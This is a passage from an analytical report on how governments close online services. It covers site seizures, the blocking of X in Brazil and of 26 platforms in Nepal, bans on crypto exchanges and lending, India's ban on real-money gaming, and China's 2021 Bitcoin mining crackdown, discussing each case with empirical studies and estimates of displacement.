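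Part of the difference is that prosecutors reached Megaupload's staff, money, servers and domain name at the same time. The Pirate Bay was also easier to copy. It mostly held small files that pointed to material on other people's computers, so a few volunteers could restore it on another host. Megaupload stored its users' files itself, which required many servers.

### Two sex-advertising sites

The best measurement of displacement, in which activity moves elsewhere after a shutdown, comes from the United States. In March 2018, Congress passed a package of bills that made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, voluntarily closed its personals section two days later, before the new law took effect on 11 April. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertising, after its founders were indicted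 for money laundering.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 American cities. All of them lost both services, but some had relied on them much more than others. For each city the researchers calculated how many sex advertisements the two services had carried each month per 100,000 people. Then they estimated:

outcome = b × (earlier advertisements × after the closures) + city effect + month effect

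The city and month effects are fixed effects, like those in the cross-country studies. If the closures pushed advertisers to other sites, advertising on those sites should have grown most in the cities that had relied most on Craigslist and Backpage, so b should be positive.

The researchers found that by the seventh month, every 100 advertisements lost from the two services had led to 73 new ones on other sites. This rebound was still growing when the data ended. More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States, where American prosecutors had much less power. Some remaining sites also moved their registration abroad.

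The closures had no statistically significant effect on reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. The estimated changes ranged from a 2.5% fall in trafficking cases to a 5.7% rise in arrests. These findings warrant some caution because much trafficking goes unreported and the study covers only nine months after the closures. Because the model includes a month effect, it also would not detect any change that was the same in every city, such as the new law deterring traffickers equally across the country.

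Zeng and colleagues suggest that blocking many sites through internet providers might work better, since a block can also reach foreign sites. They cite research on piracy in which blocking enough sites led some people to pay for legal copies, whereas closing one or two mostly sent users to the remaining sites. Seizing Backpage closed the site but did little to reduce the market it had served.

### X in Brazil and 26 platforms in Nepal

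Brazil's suspension of X in 2024 had the narrower aim of making the company obey court orders. X had refused to block accounts that Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered it to block. It then closed its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative in the country. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it complied. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach it.

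Brazil has thousands of internet providers, and most of them blocked X within days. One provider, Starlink, refused at first. But Moraes had already frozen its Brazilian bank accounts because he considered it part of the same business group as X, and it soon complied. In September X briefly became available again after it started using Cloudflare to carry its traffic, which left providers unable to block X without also blocking other sites. Cloudflare then helped separate X's traffic, and the block resumed.

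X gave in after about five weeks. It blocked the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines, and service returned on 8 October. Many Brazilians had moved to a rival, Bluesky, but this did not matter to the court because its dispute was only with X. The case also shows that how a firm responds to a government can depend on what it has within that government's reach. Starlink obeyed in Brazil, where it had a legal business and bank accounts to lose, but reportedly made its service free for protesters in Iran, where it had neither.

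Nepal tried a similar tactic a year later with very different results. On 4 September 2025, the government ordered providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, because the companies had not registered with the communications ministry. The providers complied, but TikTok had registered and stayed available, so young people already angry about corruption could keep organising there. At least 19 people died in the protests on 8 September. The government lifted the block that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day.

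### Conditions that recur

A shutdown is faster when there are few control points, as in Egypt. Schneier and Rosson argue that a country with one mobile provider or two cables to the outside world is easy to cut off, and that a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States because its internet is so complex. But Brazil imposed a national block through thousands of providers. The number of firms may matter less than whether each has a licence, staff or bank account that the state can target.

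Those local ties are the most consistent condition for compliance. They were present in every network case, and courts used them against Megaupload and Starlink. X had tried to remove its ties to Brazil, but it did not want to lose its users there.

A legal basis seems to affect how often governments attempt shutdowns, and in what form, more than whether operators comply. Bangladeshi operators obeyed a spoken instruction, while Indian operators receive signed orders. In the American cases, though, prosecutors needed an indictment before they could seize anything, and Horten expects a British ban on X to take long preparation and face repeated appeals.

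Whether a shutdown keeps working also depends on whether the government can bear the economic loss and whether users can find a substitute. A government that imposes a blackout bears part of the loss, so it must either tolerate the damage or limit it, as Iran did with its domestic network and India did with local orders. The state loses much less from closing a platform and can keep it closed indefinitely, but users are more likely to find a substitute. The sex-advertising market moved abroad within months because the remaining sites looked and worked much like the old ones. Iranians had no comparable alternative to the internet, and most of them stayed offline until their government reconnected them.

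## Financial services: bans and closures of exchanges, lenders and gaming sites

Online financial services are easier to close than most websites because they can rarely handle customers' money without a bank. A government that can't reach an exchange's servers can often still reach the bank that takes its deposits, so established firms tend to comply with closure orders. The shutdown may not last, though, since customers can often trade directly with each other or find a foreign provider.

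### Where a government can stop a financial service

A cryptocurrency exchange is a business where customers buy and sell currencies such as Bitcoin. *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026), a working paper from France's central bank, describes how a typical exchange operates. The exchange keeps customers' coins in its own digital wallet and records their trades in its own ledger. Customers can usually trade only in their local currency, partly because they need a bank account in the country where they registered.

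The government can act against an exchange in several ways. For example, a regulator can withdraw the exchange's licence. This leaves the website online but exposes the staff to prosecution and gives other licensed firms a reason to stop dealing with the exchange.

The central bank can also tell banks to close the exchange's accounts, which stops customers from depositing or withdrawing local currency. Banks have a strong incentive to comply because a banking licence is worth far more than one exchange's business. Such an order can hurt even a foreign exchange with no local office if it collects money through local accounts.

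Banks can block card payments to gambling sites in a similar way. Every business that accepts cards has a four-digit code for its line of work, and gambling has its own, so a bank can decline every payment with that code without knowing anything about the particular site. Some operators avoid the block by processing payments under a misleading code, which works until the bank or card network notices.

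Identity checks make it harder for users to hide where they live. Rules against money laundering require exchanges to verify their customers' identities, usually from official documents. A user in Lagos can appear to be in London by using a VPN, but would still lack a British passport. If a government orders an exchange to turn away its residents, the exchange can't plausibly claim not to know who they are. Police or tax officials may also be able to use the records to trace customers after the exchange closes.

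An exchange holds its customers' money, which helps the authorities because they can freeze it, but also means that an abrupt closure harms the public. Customers of a closed exchange may wait years for repayment, whereas users of a blocked messaging app can install another one. A government that wants to avoid this harm has to let the exchange keep paying withdrawals for a while after it stops taking deposits.

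Decentralised exchanges remove many of these control points. They use software to trade coins directly between users' wallets, so no company holds the money. However, users still have to turn their wages into cryptocurrency, which usually involves a bank.

### Which governments ban cryptocurrency

In her master's thesis at Central European University, *Governmental Response to Bitcoin*, Horban (2020) classified the cryptocurrency policies of 172 economies as of 2018. Of these, 35 had banned cryptocurrency, 112 were neutral and 25 had deliberately recognised it as legal. Her definition of a ban includes implicit bans and the absence of any law that would decriminalise cryptocurrency.

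She then used an ordered logit model, a form of logistic regression for outcomes with a natural order, on the 130 economies for which she had complete data:

log(P(more permissive than category j) / P(category j or stricter)) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … − cⱼ

The categories, from least to most permissive, are ban, neutral and legal. Each c is an estimated boundary between neighbouring categories. A positive coefficient means a country with a higher value on that predictor is likely to be more permissive.

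| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy (Polity score, −10 to 10) | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| Corruption rank (higher means more corrupt) | −0.011 | 0.006 |
| Inflation | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Remittances as a share of national income | −0.007 | 0.024 |
| Income per head (logarithm) | 0.000 | 0.212 |

Democracy is the only predictor significant at the 5% level. With the other predictors at their average values, the predicted chance of a ban is about 44% for a country with a democracy score of −7 and 12% for a country with a score of 10. Horban reports that each extra point of democracy lowers the chance of a ban by 1.5 percentage points and raises the chance of legal recognition by 0.1. The 0.1 is probably a misprint for 1.0, since the changes across the three categories must add to zero and a second version of the model gives 1.0.

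The coding of countries is a bigger problem. The index includes Taiwan and Lithuania in its list of bans, although cryptocurrency businesses were operating in both. It lists India as neutral, although India's central bank told banks in April 2018 to stop serving cryptocurrency businesses. It lists South Korea as legal, although the country banned one kind of cryptocurrency fundraising in 2017. The index contains only 35 bans, so recoding a few countries could noticeably change the estimates.

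Heather-Leigh Ba and Ömer Faruk Şen, political scientists at the University of Missouri, studied why governments restrict or ban cryptocurrency in a 2024 article in the *Review of International Political Economy*. DL News' *Why Bitcoin can’t pose a threat to the global order* reports that they found three conditions that make restrictions or bans more likely: a fixed exchange rate, capital controls (limits on moving money across borders), and authoritarian government. A recent currency crisis had no statistically significant relationship with bans.

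Capital controls give governments a clear motive to close cryptocurrency exchanges. If residents can buy only a limited amount of foreign currency each year, someone who has used up that allowance can buy Bitcoin with local money and sell it abroad for dollars. If enough people do this, the local price of Bitcoin also reveals a market price for the dollar, which may be embarrassingly different from the official one. A government with a floating currency and no capital controls has much less to lose from these trades.

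Horban's model omits exchange-rate policy and capital controls. If autocracies use them more often, they may explain part of the apparent effect of democracy in her results.

Lack of democracy predicts both cryptocurrency bans and network shutdowns, but their other predictors differ. Network shutdowns cluster around protests, elections and coups, while a government that fixes its exchange rate has a continuing reason to keep cryptocurrency out. Shutdowns are more common in poorer countries, but Horban found no effect of income on bans. This comparison is rough because she measured standing policies in a single year, while the shutdown studies followed events over time.

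Unlike the lists of network shutdowns, an index of bans includes orders that nobody enforced, so a country can be on it while its residents trade freely.

Estimates of how common cryptocurrency bans are depend on whether they include partial ones. The *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker* from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, covered 75 countries in July 2025. Of these, 45 allowed all cryptocurrency activities, 20 prohibited at least one, and 10 had a general ban. The share of countries with a ban was therefore 13% counting only general bans, or 40% including partial ones. An order that only stops banks from serving exchanges counts as a partial ban, but it may affect ordinary users more than a general ban that the police do not enforce.

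### Forced closures and ordinary failures

Cryptocurrency exchanges often close without government intervention. Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* examined 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022 and found that 327 (40%) had closed. It also summarises earlier work by Moore and Christin, who found that 45% of Bitcoin exchanges founded before 2013 had shut down and that the main predictor of early closure was low trading volume, which suggests ordinary business failure.

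Mukherjee and Moore used survival analysis to estimate how long exchanges last. Each time an exchange closes, the estimated survival rate falls, by 1% if 100 exchanges were open. Exchanges still open when the data end count as survivors up to that date, so the researchers don't have to guess when they will close. About 75% of exchanges lasted at least three years, and the median lifetime was close to seven years. The median is approximate, partly because the researchers had no reliable start date for 270 exchanges and used December 2016 for all of them.

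Exchanges that accepted American customers had 48% higher odds of being closed. Mukherjee and Moore suggest that regulation may be the reason, since American agencies have penalised exchanges and shut some down. However, exchanges based in OECD countries were no more likely to close than others. If strict regulators were closing many exchanges, those in OECD countries would probably have closed more often, although an exchange's official address may be a poor guide to which government it has to worry about.

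*The crypto collapse chronicles* (Sapkota, 2025) comes closer to separating the causes. It covers 845 exchanges up to February 2023, of which 366 had "defaulted", meaning they had stopped operating, run into financial difficulty or gone bankrupt. The causes come from a website that tracks exchanges and include business problems, regulation, scams, hacking, rebranding and disappearance. Sapkota finds that business problems, regulation and scams contributed almost equally, but that most of the exchanges that failed after 2018 vanished without giving a reason.

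Sapkota gives no total for government closures in the text, but the description implies an upper limit. If three causes were about equally common, each can account for at most about a third of the 366 defaults, or 122. The number attributed to regulation must be lower, because hacks, rebrandings and unexplained disappearances make up some of the total. That number presumably also includes firms that closed because complying with new rules was too expensive, so direct closure orders would be fewer still.

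In some cases, it is clear whether a government caused an exchange to close. BTC-China closed in 2017 during a Chinese crackdown, and BTC-e stopped operating the same year after American authorities accused it of money laundering. By contrast, Canada's QuadrigaCX filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after the death of its chief executive, the only person with the keys to $190 million of cryptocurrency.

Failure rates are a poor guide to how tough a government is. Singapore had the most failed exchanges in Sapkota's data, with 41, but another 55 were still running, and its failure rate of 43% was the same as the whole sample's. Exchanges in countries with high transparency scores were more likely to fail, which could mean that less corrupt governments enforce the rules or just that failures there are easier to find.

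*Correlates of Risk* (Patil and Li, 2025) finds that, among more than 800 exchanges, those with weak regulators and opaque owners were more likely to be involved in enforcement actions. This and the earlier finding could both be true, although they seem opposed, because an enforcement action may end in a fine rather than a closure, and many exchanges that fail have never faced one. An exchange can also face enforcement from a foreign government because its own regulator did nothing.

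A better study would treat each cause of closure as a separate risk. An exchange's total risk of closing in a given month would then be:

total risk = risk of a government closure + risk of business failure + risk of fraud or theft

Researchers could estimate how institutions affect each part. A strong court system might raise the first part and lower the third, leaving the total unchanged, so the existing models would show no effect. The main obstacle is that many closures have no recorded cause.

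### China's peer-to-peer lenders

China closed its entire online peer-to-peer lending industry, but over several years and partly by letting it collapse. The sites were supposed to match savers with borrowers without taking financial risk themselves, but many pooled savers' money and promised fixed returns. The best-known, Ezubao, took about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people before the authorities shut it in December 2015. Most of the investments it advertised were fake.

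In August 2016 regulators prohibited lending sites from pooling money or guaranteeing returns and required them to keep customers' funds at a bank. They also capped an individual's borrowing at 200,000 yuan on one site and 1 million across all sites. Banks could effectively veto a site by refusing to hold its customers' money, because a site that found no willing bank couldn't comply. Sites also had to register with local authorities, which repeatedly delayed registration.

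Hundreds of sites failed in the summer of 2018 as frightened savers tried to withdraw their money. From early 2019 the government pressed most of the remaining sites to close or become another kind of lender, and some provinces banned the business outright. In November 2020 Liu Fushou, chief lawyer at the national banking regulator, said that the number of sites had fallen from a peak of about 5,000 to zero.

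The government did not order all 5,000 closures. Many of the sites had failed or turned out to be frauds before the final campaign, and tighter rules probably brought down some weak firms that might have lasted longer. Even so, a licensed industry did not return, which makes the closure more lasting than most platform bans. Borrowers could legally use bank-funded online loans instead, including those arranged through Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay.

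Customers bore much of the cost. In August 2020 the regulator's chairman, Guo Shuqing, said savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion. Although China had strong control over the firms, it was much less able to recover the money, because a government that can force a lender to stop making loans within a day can't make borrowers repay that quickly.

### Nigeria's bank ban

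On 5 February 2021 Nigeria's central bank told banks to identify customers who dealt in cryptocurrency or ran exchanges and to close their accounts immediately. The order relied only on banks, which the central bank already supervised. It didn't make owning cryptocurrency a crime or try to close foreign exchanges.

Exchanges quickly lost the ability to accept naira, the local currency, through their bank accounts. However, in 2022 the central bank fined several banks for failing to close accounts. It fined Access Bank 500 million naira, or about $1.2 million.

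Traders moved to peer-to-peer markets, where customers trade directly with each other. The buyer finds a seller on a website, which locks the seller's coins. The buyer then sends naira by bank transfer, and the website releases the coins once the seller confirms that the money has arrived. The bank sees only what looks like an ordinary payment between two people.

NEOMA, a French business school, describes Nigeria as one of the world's largest Bitcoin markets despite the ban, with high trading volumes on decentralised exchanges. It dates the ban to 2017, when the central bank first warned banks against dealing in virtual currencies. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimated Nigeria's transaction volume at about $57 billion in the year to June 2023. Such estimates are uncertain because analysts have to infer where users live, but a large market almost certainly survived.

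In December 2023 Nigeria's central bank let banks serve licensed cryptocurrency businesses again. Two months later, as the naira fell sharply, the government acted against Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Telecoms companies blocked its website, and the authorities detained two of its executives who had come to the country for talks. Binance ended its naira services in early March 2024.

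The second campaign worked through network operators and staff, and it removed a major peer-to-peer market that the bank order had left open. But it succeeded partly because Binance had sent executives to Nigeria, which other firms are now less likely to do.

### India's ban on real-money games

India has tried to close financial services through both its central bank and parliament. In 2018 the central bank ordered banks to stop serving cryptocurrency exchanges, and some Indian exchanges closed or changed to peer-to-peer trading. Compliance lasted nearly two years, until India's independent Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate in March 2020, partly because the central bank had not shown that exchanges had harmed the banks it supervised. The exchanges could then use banks again.

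The government chose a stronger legal basis, an act of Parliament, when it banned online games played for money. Several states had already tried to ban them, but high courts had struck down laws in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, largely because Indian law treats games of skill differently from gambling. Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in August 2025, within two days of its introduction. The act prohibits any online game in which players stake money hoping to win money, whether the game depends on skill, chance or both. Competitive video gaming and social games without stakes remain legal.

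Under the act, people who offer the games face up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees (about $115,000), and banks and payment firms may not process the payments. Advertising the games is a separate offence, and the government can order websites blocked. Players don't commit an offence. The government justified the law with an estimate that 450 million people lost about 200 billion rupees a year on such games. That is an average of less than 450 rupees each, though the losses were presumably very uneven.

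Dream11, a fantasy-sports site that had sponsored the national cricket team, complied within days by stopping its paid contests, and so did rivals including Mobile Premier League and Zupee. The government had not yet formally brought the law into force. But these were Indian companies with Indian managers, investors and bank accounts, so waiting to see how strictly the government enforced the law would have been dangerous.

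The operator of A23, a rummy and poker site, challenged the act in Karnataka's high court, and other companies sued in Delhi and Madhya Pradesh. They argued that parliament had no power to ban games of skill and that the ban violated their right to carry on a business. On 8 September 2025 the Supreme Court transferred the cases to itself, which prevented the high courts from reaching different conclusions. By the end of 2025 the court had not suspended the act or ruled on whether it was constitutional, and the large domestic operators had not restored their paid games.

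The operators also argued that players would move to offshore betting sites. This is plausible because such sites had been hard to suppress even before the ban, whereas the companies easiest to close were those that had been paying Indian taxes and checking their customers' identities. The Indian government issued about 1,500 blocking orders against betting and gaming sites from 2022 to June 2025, but a blocked site can reopen at a new address. Offshore operators have no Indian licence or staff to lose, so restricting payments is the most promising way to control them. But, much like the Nigerian market, these sites can take deposits through cryptocurrency or personal accounts rented from other people.

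### What continues after a ban

Price differences between countries can show whether a bank ban affects a market that has gone partly underground. Bitcoin should cost the same everywhere after conversion into one currency. Suppose it sells for $60,000 in the United States and for 57 million units of a currency that trades at 1,000 to the dollar. The local price is then $57,000, or 5% lower. Traders would normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until the gap closed, but the gap can last if banks won't handle the payments.

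Dufouleur collected cryptocurrency rules from 28 countries and Bitcoin prices in 22. She dated each rule from when it took effect, since governments often announce rules that they never enforce. Her model uses fixed effects for countries and weeks. Partial bans, which mostly restrict banks, were associated with larger price gaps and lower local prices, while rules that brought exchanges into ordinary banking or securities law were associated with smaller gaps. In a further test, these effects appeared in the long term but not the short term.

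The larger gaps suggest that banks obeyed at least some of the orders and that the orders made local markets harder to enter. But there was still a local price to measure, so trading had continued. The data are of little use for studying bans that ended organised trading altogether, because such bans would leave no local price. Governments may also tighten capital controls when they restrict banks, and country fixed effects wouldn't separate the effects of the two.

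Even a broad, actively enforced ban did not end cryptocurrency ownership in China. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American group that promotes Bitcoin, regulators barred banks and payment companies from cryptocurrency business in May 2021, and the central bank prohibited all exchange that September. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes police raids, exchange closures and online censorship. It also cites an estimate by the payments company Triple-A that at least 60 million people in China, about 4% of the population, owned cryptocurrency in 2023, though some of them may have bought it before the ban.

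Sellers can move abroad as well as go underground. In September 2017 China and South Korea banned initial coin offerings, in which a new company raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker compared quarterly offerings in up to 108 countries between 2015 and 2019, using ratings from a specialist website to separate promising projects from poor ones.

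The number of offerings in other countries rose soon after the ban, mostly because of low-rated projects. The amount of money raised did not, so sellers seem to have moved more readily than investors. Over the longer term the number of offerings fell, mainly among low-rated projects, while the number of high-rated ones stayed fairly steady. Bellavitis and colleagues argue that entrepreneurs hurried to sell tokens before other governments copied the ban, and that the ban eventually reduced the share of low-quality projects in the market.

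The short-term rush is easier to attribute to the ban than the later decline is. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, which would have discouraged investors everywhere, and because the ban could have affected every country, there is no comparison group for separating the two effects. Worldwide, offerings raised about $7 billion in 2017, $19.7 billion in 2018 and $4.1 billion in the first ten months of 2019. If the ban had greatly reduced demand for tokens, the effect should have appeared before 2019, but the amount raised nearly tripled in 2018.

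## Compute-intensive services: what cryptocurrency mining bans show

A government can often close a cryptocurrency exchange through its bank. A cryptocurrency mine, which earns newly created coins, may have no local bank account or customers, but it needs a large supply of electricity to run. In 2021 China used local officials and power companies to shut down most of its mines in about five weeks. Many miners then moved their machines abroad or went into hiding, and in 2026 China still had the third-largest share of Bitcoin mining in the world.

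### Mining and AI computing

Computers around the world maintain Bitcoin's shared ledger, with no company in charge. They compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, by finding a number that solves a mathematical puzzle, which they can only do by repeated guessing. One computer wins about every ten minutes, and at the time of China's ban the prize was 6.25 new bitcoins. Each guess is called a hash, and the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Miners measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

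This guessing uses a lot of electricity. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (Platt, Ojeka and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 84 terawatt-hours a year for the entire Bitcoin network in mid-2022, with theoretical lower and upper limits of 40 and 138.

Mining resembles AI computing in ways that matter to a government trying to stop it. Both use large numbers of specialised chips, often at big sites that draw power around the clock, and both tend to cluster where electricity is cheap. Some sites are switching from one to the other. Publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), a quarterly report from the mining-services company Luxor.

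A cryptocurrency mine is easier to move than an AI data centre. It needs little bandwidth and serves no customers, so it can go offline for a month without disrupting anyone's service. Many miners keep their machines in shipping containers. George, Han and Salvo (2026) point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* that AI data centres have more money tied up in cooling and fibre-optic connections. However, an AI company with several data centres can send its work to another site without moving any machines.

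### China's 2021 ban

China had already restricted cryptocurrency trading in 2017, but those rules left mining alone. By 2021 nearly 90% of the country's Bitcoin mining was in four provinces with plentiful energy: Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. George and colleagues give the dates on which officials acted against it:

| Date in 2021 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Inner Mongolia's government | Published a draft ban on new mines, leaving existing ones alone |
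| 21 May | Financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet | Promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading |
| 25 May | Inner Mongolia's government | Issued eight measures against mining |
| 9 June | Xinjiang officials | Ordered mines at industrial plants to shut down |
| 12 June | Yunnan's energy bureau | Said it would cut off miners' power |
| 18 June | Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau | Told power companies to find miners and stop supplying them immediately |

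Forkast, a news site, reports that a blanket national ban followed in September. The official reasons were carbon emissions and electricity supply, although the government was also tightening its control over electronic payments at the time.

The central government set the goal, but the provinces decided how and how quickly to pursue it. Bitcoin has no operator that officials could give orders to, so they dealt with the mines and their power suppliers.

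Researchers can check the result because anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total hash rate. The difficulty of the puzzle is public, and so is the time at which each block appears:

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2³² / average number of seconds between blocks

The software adjusts the difficulty only about every two weeks. If many machines stop between adjustments, blocks arrive more slowly and the estimate falls. A normal day has only about 144 blocks, so chance alone typically moves the daily estimate by around 8%.

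The total hash rate reached a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That was 37 days after the State Council committee's statement and nine days after Sichuan's order. The low was more than 60% below the January average of about 149 EH/s implied by the centre's figures. China's share of mining was too small to fully explain such a large fall. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, puts it at 46% in April, down from 75.5% in September 2019. George and colleagues find that the overall decline in hash rate was close to the centre's estimate of Chinese mining, so the one-day low probably exaggerates the decline.

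### How miners' locations are estimated

Because the total hash rate doesn't show where the machines are, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* uses data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. Three or four pools, which together had 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate, added up their miners' computing power by country and sent the centre the totals.

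The method assumes that an internet address shows where a miner is, and that the participating pools are typical of the rest. A miner can hide its location with a VPN or another relay service. The centre's map gave Germany 3% of world mining and Ireland 2%, although the centre knew of no significant mines in either country. Relaying slows a miner's connection, which slightly raises the chance that a rival's block will be accepted first, so miners have a reason to connect directly until their government bans mining.

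China's reported share of the world's mining hashrate was zero in July and August 2021. It jumped to 22% (30.47 EH/s) in September and was still 21% in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. They think many miners had kept running all summer behind foreign relay services, then became confident enough to use Chinese ones.

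If so, the ban was less complete than it looked. China's 46% share of a network of about 149 EH/s would be roughly 69 EH/s. If all of the 30 EH/s that appeared in September had been running in secret since the ban, only a little over half of China's mining would have stopped. That is a lower limit on the share that stopped, since some of the mines probably closed and reopened.

### Evidence from electricity

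Miners can disguise an internet address more easily than they can hide a site's power consumption. George and colleagues, economists in Singapore, used monthly electricity data from January 2018 to July 2023 to compare the four mining provinces with the rest of China. They used difference-in-differences, a method similar to the one Zeng and colleagues used to study sex advertising in American cities, and adjusted for weather, seasons and each province's own trend.

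China's cryptocurrency mining ban cut electricity use in each of the four mining provinces by an estimated 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, or about 5%. Together, the four provinces used 4,679 gigawatt-hours less a month, equal to 0.59% of China's electricity use.

Consumption had not been falling faster in the mining provinces before the ban, which supports the comparison. The results were similar after controlling for Covid restrictions and night-time light, a proxy for economic activity. They also changed little after controlling for the central government's warnings to nine provinces in June 2021 about missing their energy targets. Those warnings could also have reduced consumption in the mining provinces, because two of the nine, Xinjiang and Yunnan, were mining provinces.

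The data are good evidence that a lot of mining stopped, but weaker evidence of how much. Over a year, the estimate would come to 56 terawatt-hours, two-thirds of the 84 that Platt and colleagues cite for Bitcoin mining worldwide in 2022. A country with 46% of the Bitcoin network would have used about 39 terawatt-hours. Chinese miners of other cryptocurrencies may account for some of the difference. But the study has only four mining provinces, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could shift the result considerably.

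Sichuan was the only one of the four provinces where electricity consumption did not fall. Its officials were slow to act and at first enforced the ban leniently, and its many small dams may have supplied hidden mines with power from outside the public grid. However, Bitcoin's hash rate reached its low soon after Sichuan's order, in the rainy season, when miners normally gathered there for cheap hydropower. The hash rate probably could not have fallen so far if most of them had kept mining. Other electricity use in Sichuan may have grown at the same time and hidden part of the drop in consumption by miners.

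### Where the machines went

A mining ban in one country makes mining more profitable everywhere else. Bitcoin pays out the same total however many miners compete for it, so an individual miner can expect:

income = (miner's hash rate / total hash rate) × total rewards

If 46% of the machines stopped and nothing else changed, each remaining miner's share would grow by a factor of 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85. Income would rise by the same factor once the puzzle's difficulty had adjusted. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues argue in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) that the extra profit draws in new machines, including idle ones from the country with the ban, until the total hash rate recovers. By 21 December 2021, the hash rate had reached 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record.

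Chinese miners were used to moving their machines with the seasons. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, and then miners moved their machines back to the coal-powered north.

George and colleagues used trade records to track the machines abroad. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar goods such as keyboards and scanners, mostly because of sales to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar products, and much of the equipment went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. The hash rate in the United States more than doubled.

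Electricity use rose by an estimated 416 gigawatt-hours a month in each of five American cryptocurrency-mining states. Industrial and commercial customers accounted for the increase, while household use did not change significantly. Old coal plants in those states ran for 1.8 more hours a day.

In a model that covers both countries, the American increase offset 31% of the Chinese reduction in electricity use and 37% of the reduction in power from fossil fuels. These shares depend heavily on the model. With separate estimates for each country, they rise to 44% and 54%. The estimated fall in each Chinese mining province is 1,692 gigawatt-hours in the combined model, compared with 1,170 in the model of China alone.

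Mining also moved from China to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes lorries full of machines crossing the border, so total displacement was probably larger than the American figures suggest. Platt and colleagues judge that policies to make cryptocurrency greener have mostly failed, partly because the networks are global. That is fair for a ban meant to reduce mining worldwide, but China did remove a large amount of mining from its own territory.

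Closing an AI service would not automatically raise its rivals' income in the same way, though some of its customers would presumably switch to them. Its chips would also have more uses than Bitcoin machines, which can do little except mine Bitcoin and a few similar coins. AI data centres mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many kinds of work.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, shows how quickly owners can find another use for GPUs. Its miners used them until 15 September 2022, when a planned software change ended Ethereum mining. George and colleagues estimate that the hash rates of other coins immediately rose by 245 trillion guesses a second, or about 30% of what Ethereum had lost. The comparison is rough because a guess takes a different amount of computation for each coin. The total also includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mostly mine with specialised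 chips, and the share is 22% without them.

### Hidden mining in China today

Mining in China has continued for years despite the ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1% in late 2025 (about 145 EH/s). By June 2026 its share had fallen to 12.2% (about 115 EH/s), behind only the United States and Russia. Even the June 2026 hashrate was well above the roughly 69 EH/s of early 2021, when mining was legal, although newer machines compute far more hashes with the same electricity.

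These estimates come from Luxor, which sells services to miners. The Cambridge map's last update covers January 2022, so there is no good independent check on Luxor's estimates. Miners who operate in secret are also the hardest to locate.

China may be enforcing the ban more strictly. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (October 2025) reported rumours of police raids, and Philpot attributes the decline in Chinese mining since then to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's price also fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, which led miners everywhere to shut down older machines. But over the year to June 2026, mining fell by 8% in China and grew by 7% in the United States, so the price alone doesn't explain China's decline.

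### Kazakhstan, Iran and Kosovo

Kazakhstan's share of global cryptocurrency mining rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021. The country's electricity consumption grew by 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1% or 2%. Its old power lines could not carry enough electricity from the north, where most of it is generated, to the south. On 25 January 2022 the south lost power for about twelve hours, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

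President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then had officials close mines. In February, police and energy officials shut down sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts over five days. By mid-March the financial monitoring agency had counted 106 closures, 55 voluntary and 51 forced. The agency also said the closures had reduced consumption by 600 megawatt-hours a day. That figure can't be right if the mines had been running at capacity, because 202 megawatts of machines would use about 4,850 megawatt-hours a day.

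Estecahandy, who spent three months interviewing miners and officials in Kazakhstan, found that people with access to the grid could easily get around the rules. One mine near Taraz occupied a former textile factory and paid a reduced electricity rate, officially for making clothes. Its backers allegedly spent up to $3,000 bribing staff at the local power companies. Other mines belonged to businessmen close to the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, including one who owned power stations and distribution networks. An industry insider said this owner's employees connected mines to the grid without being told what the buildings were for.

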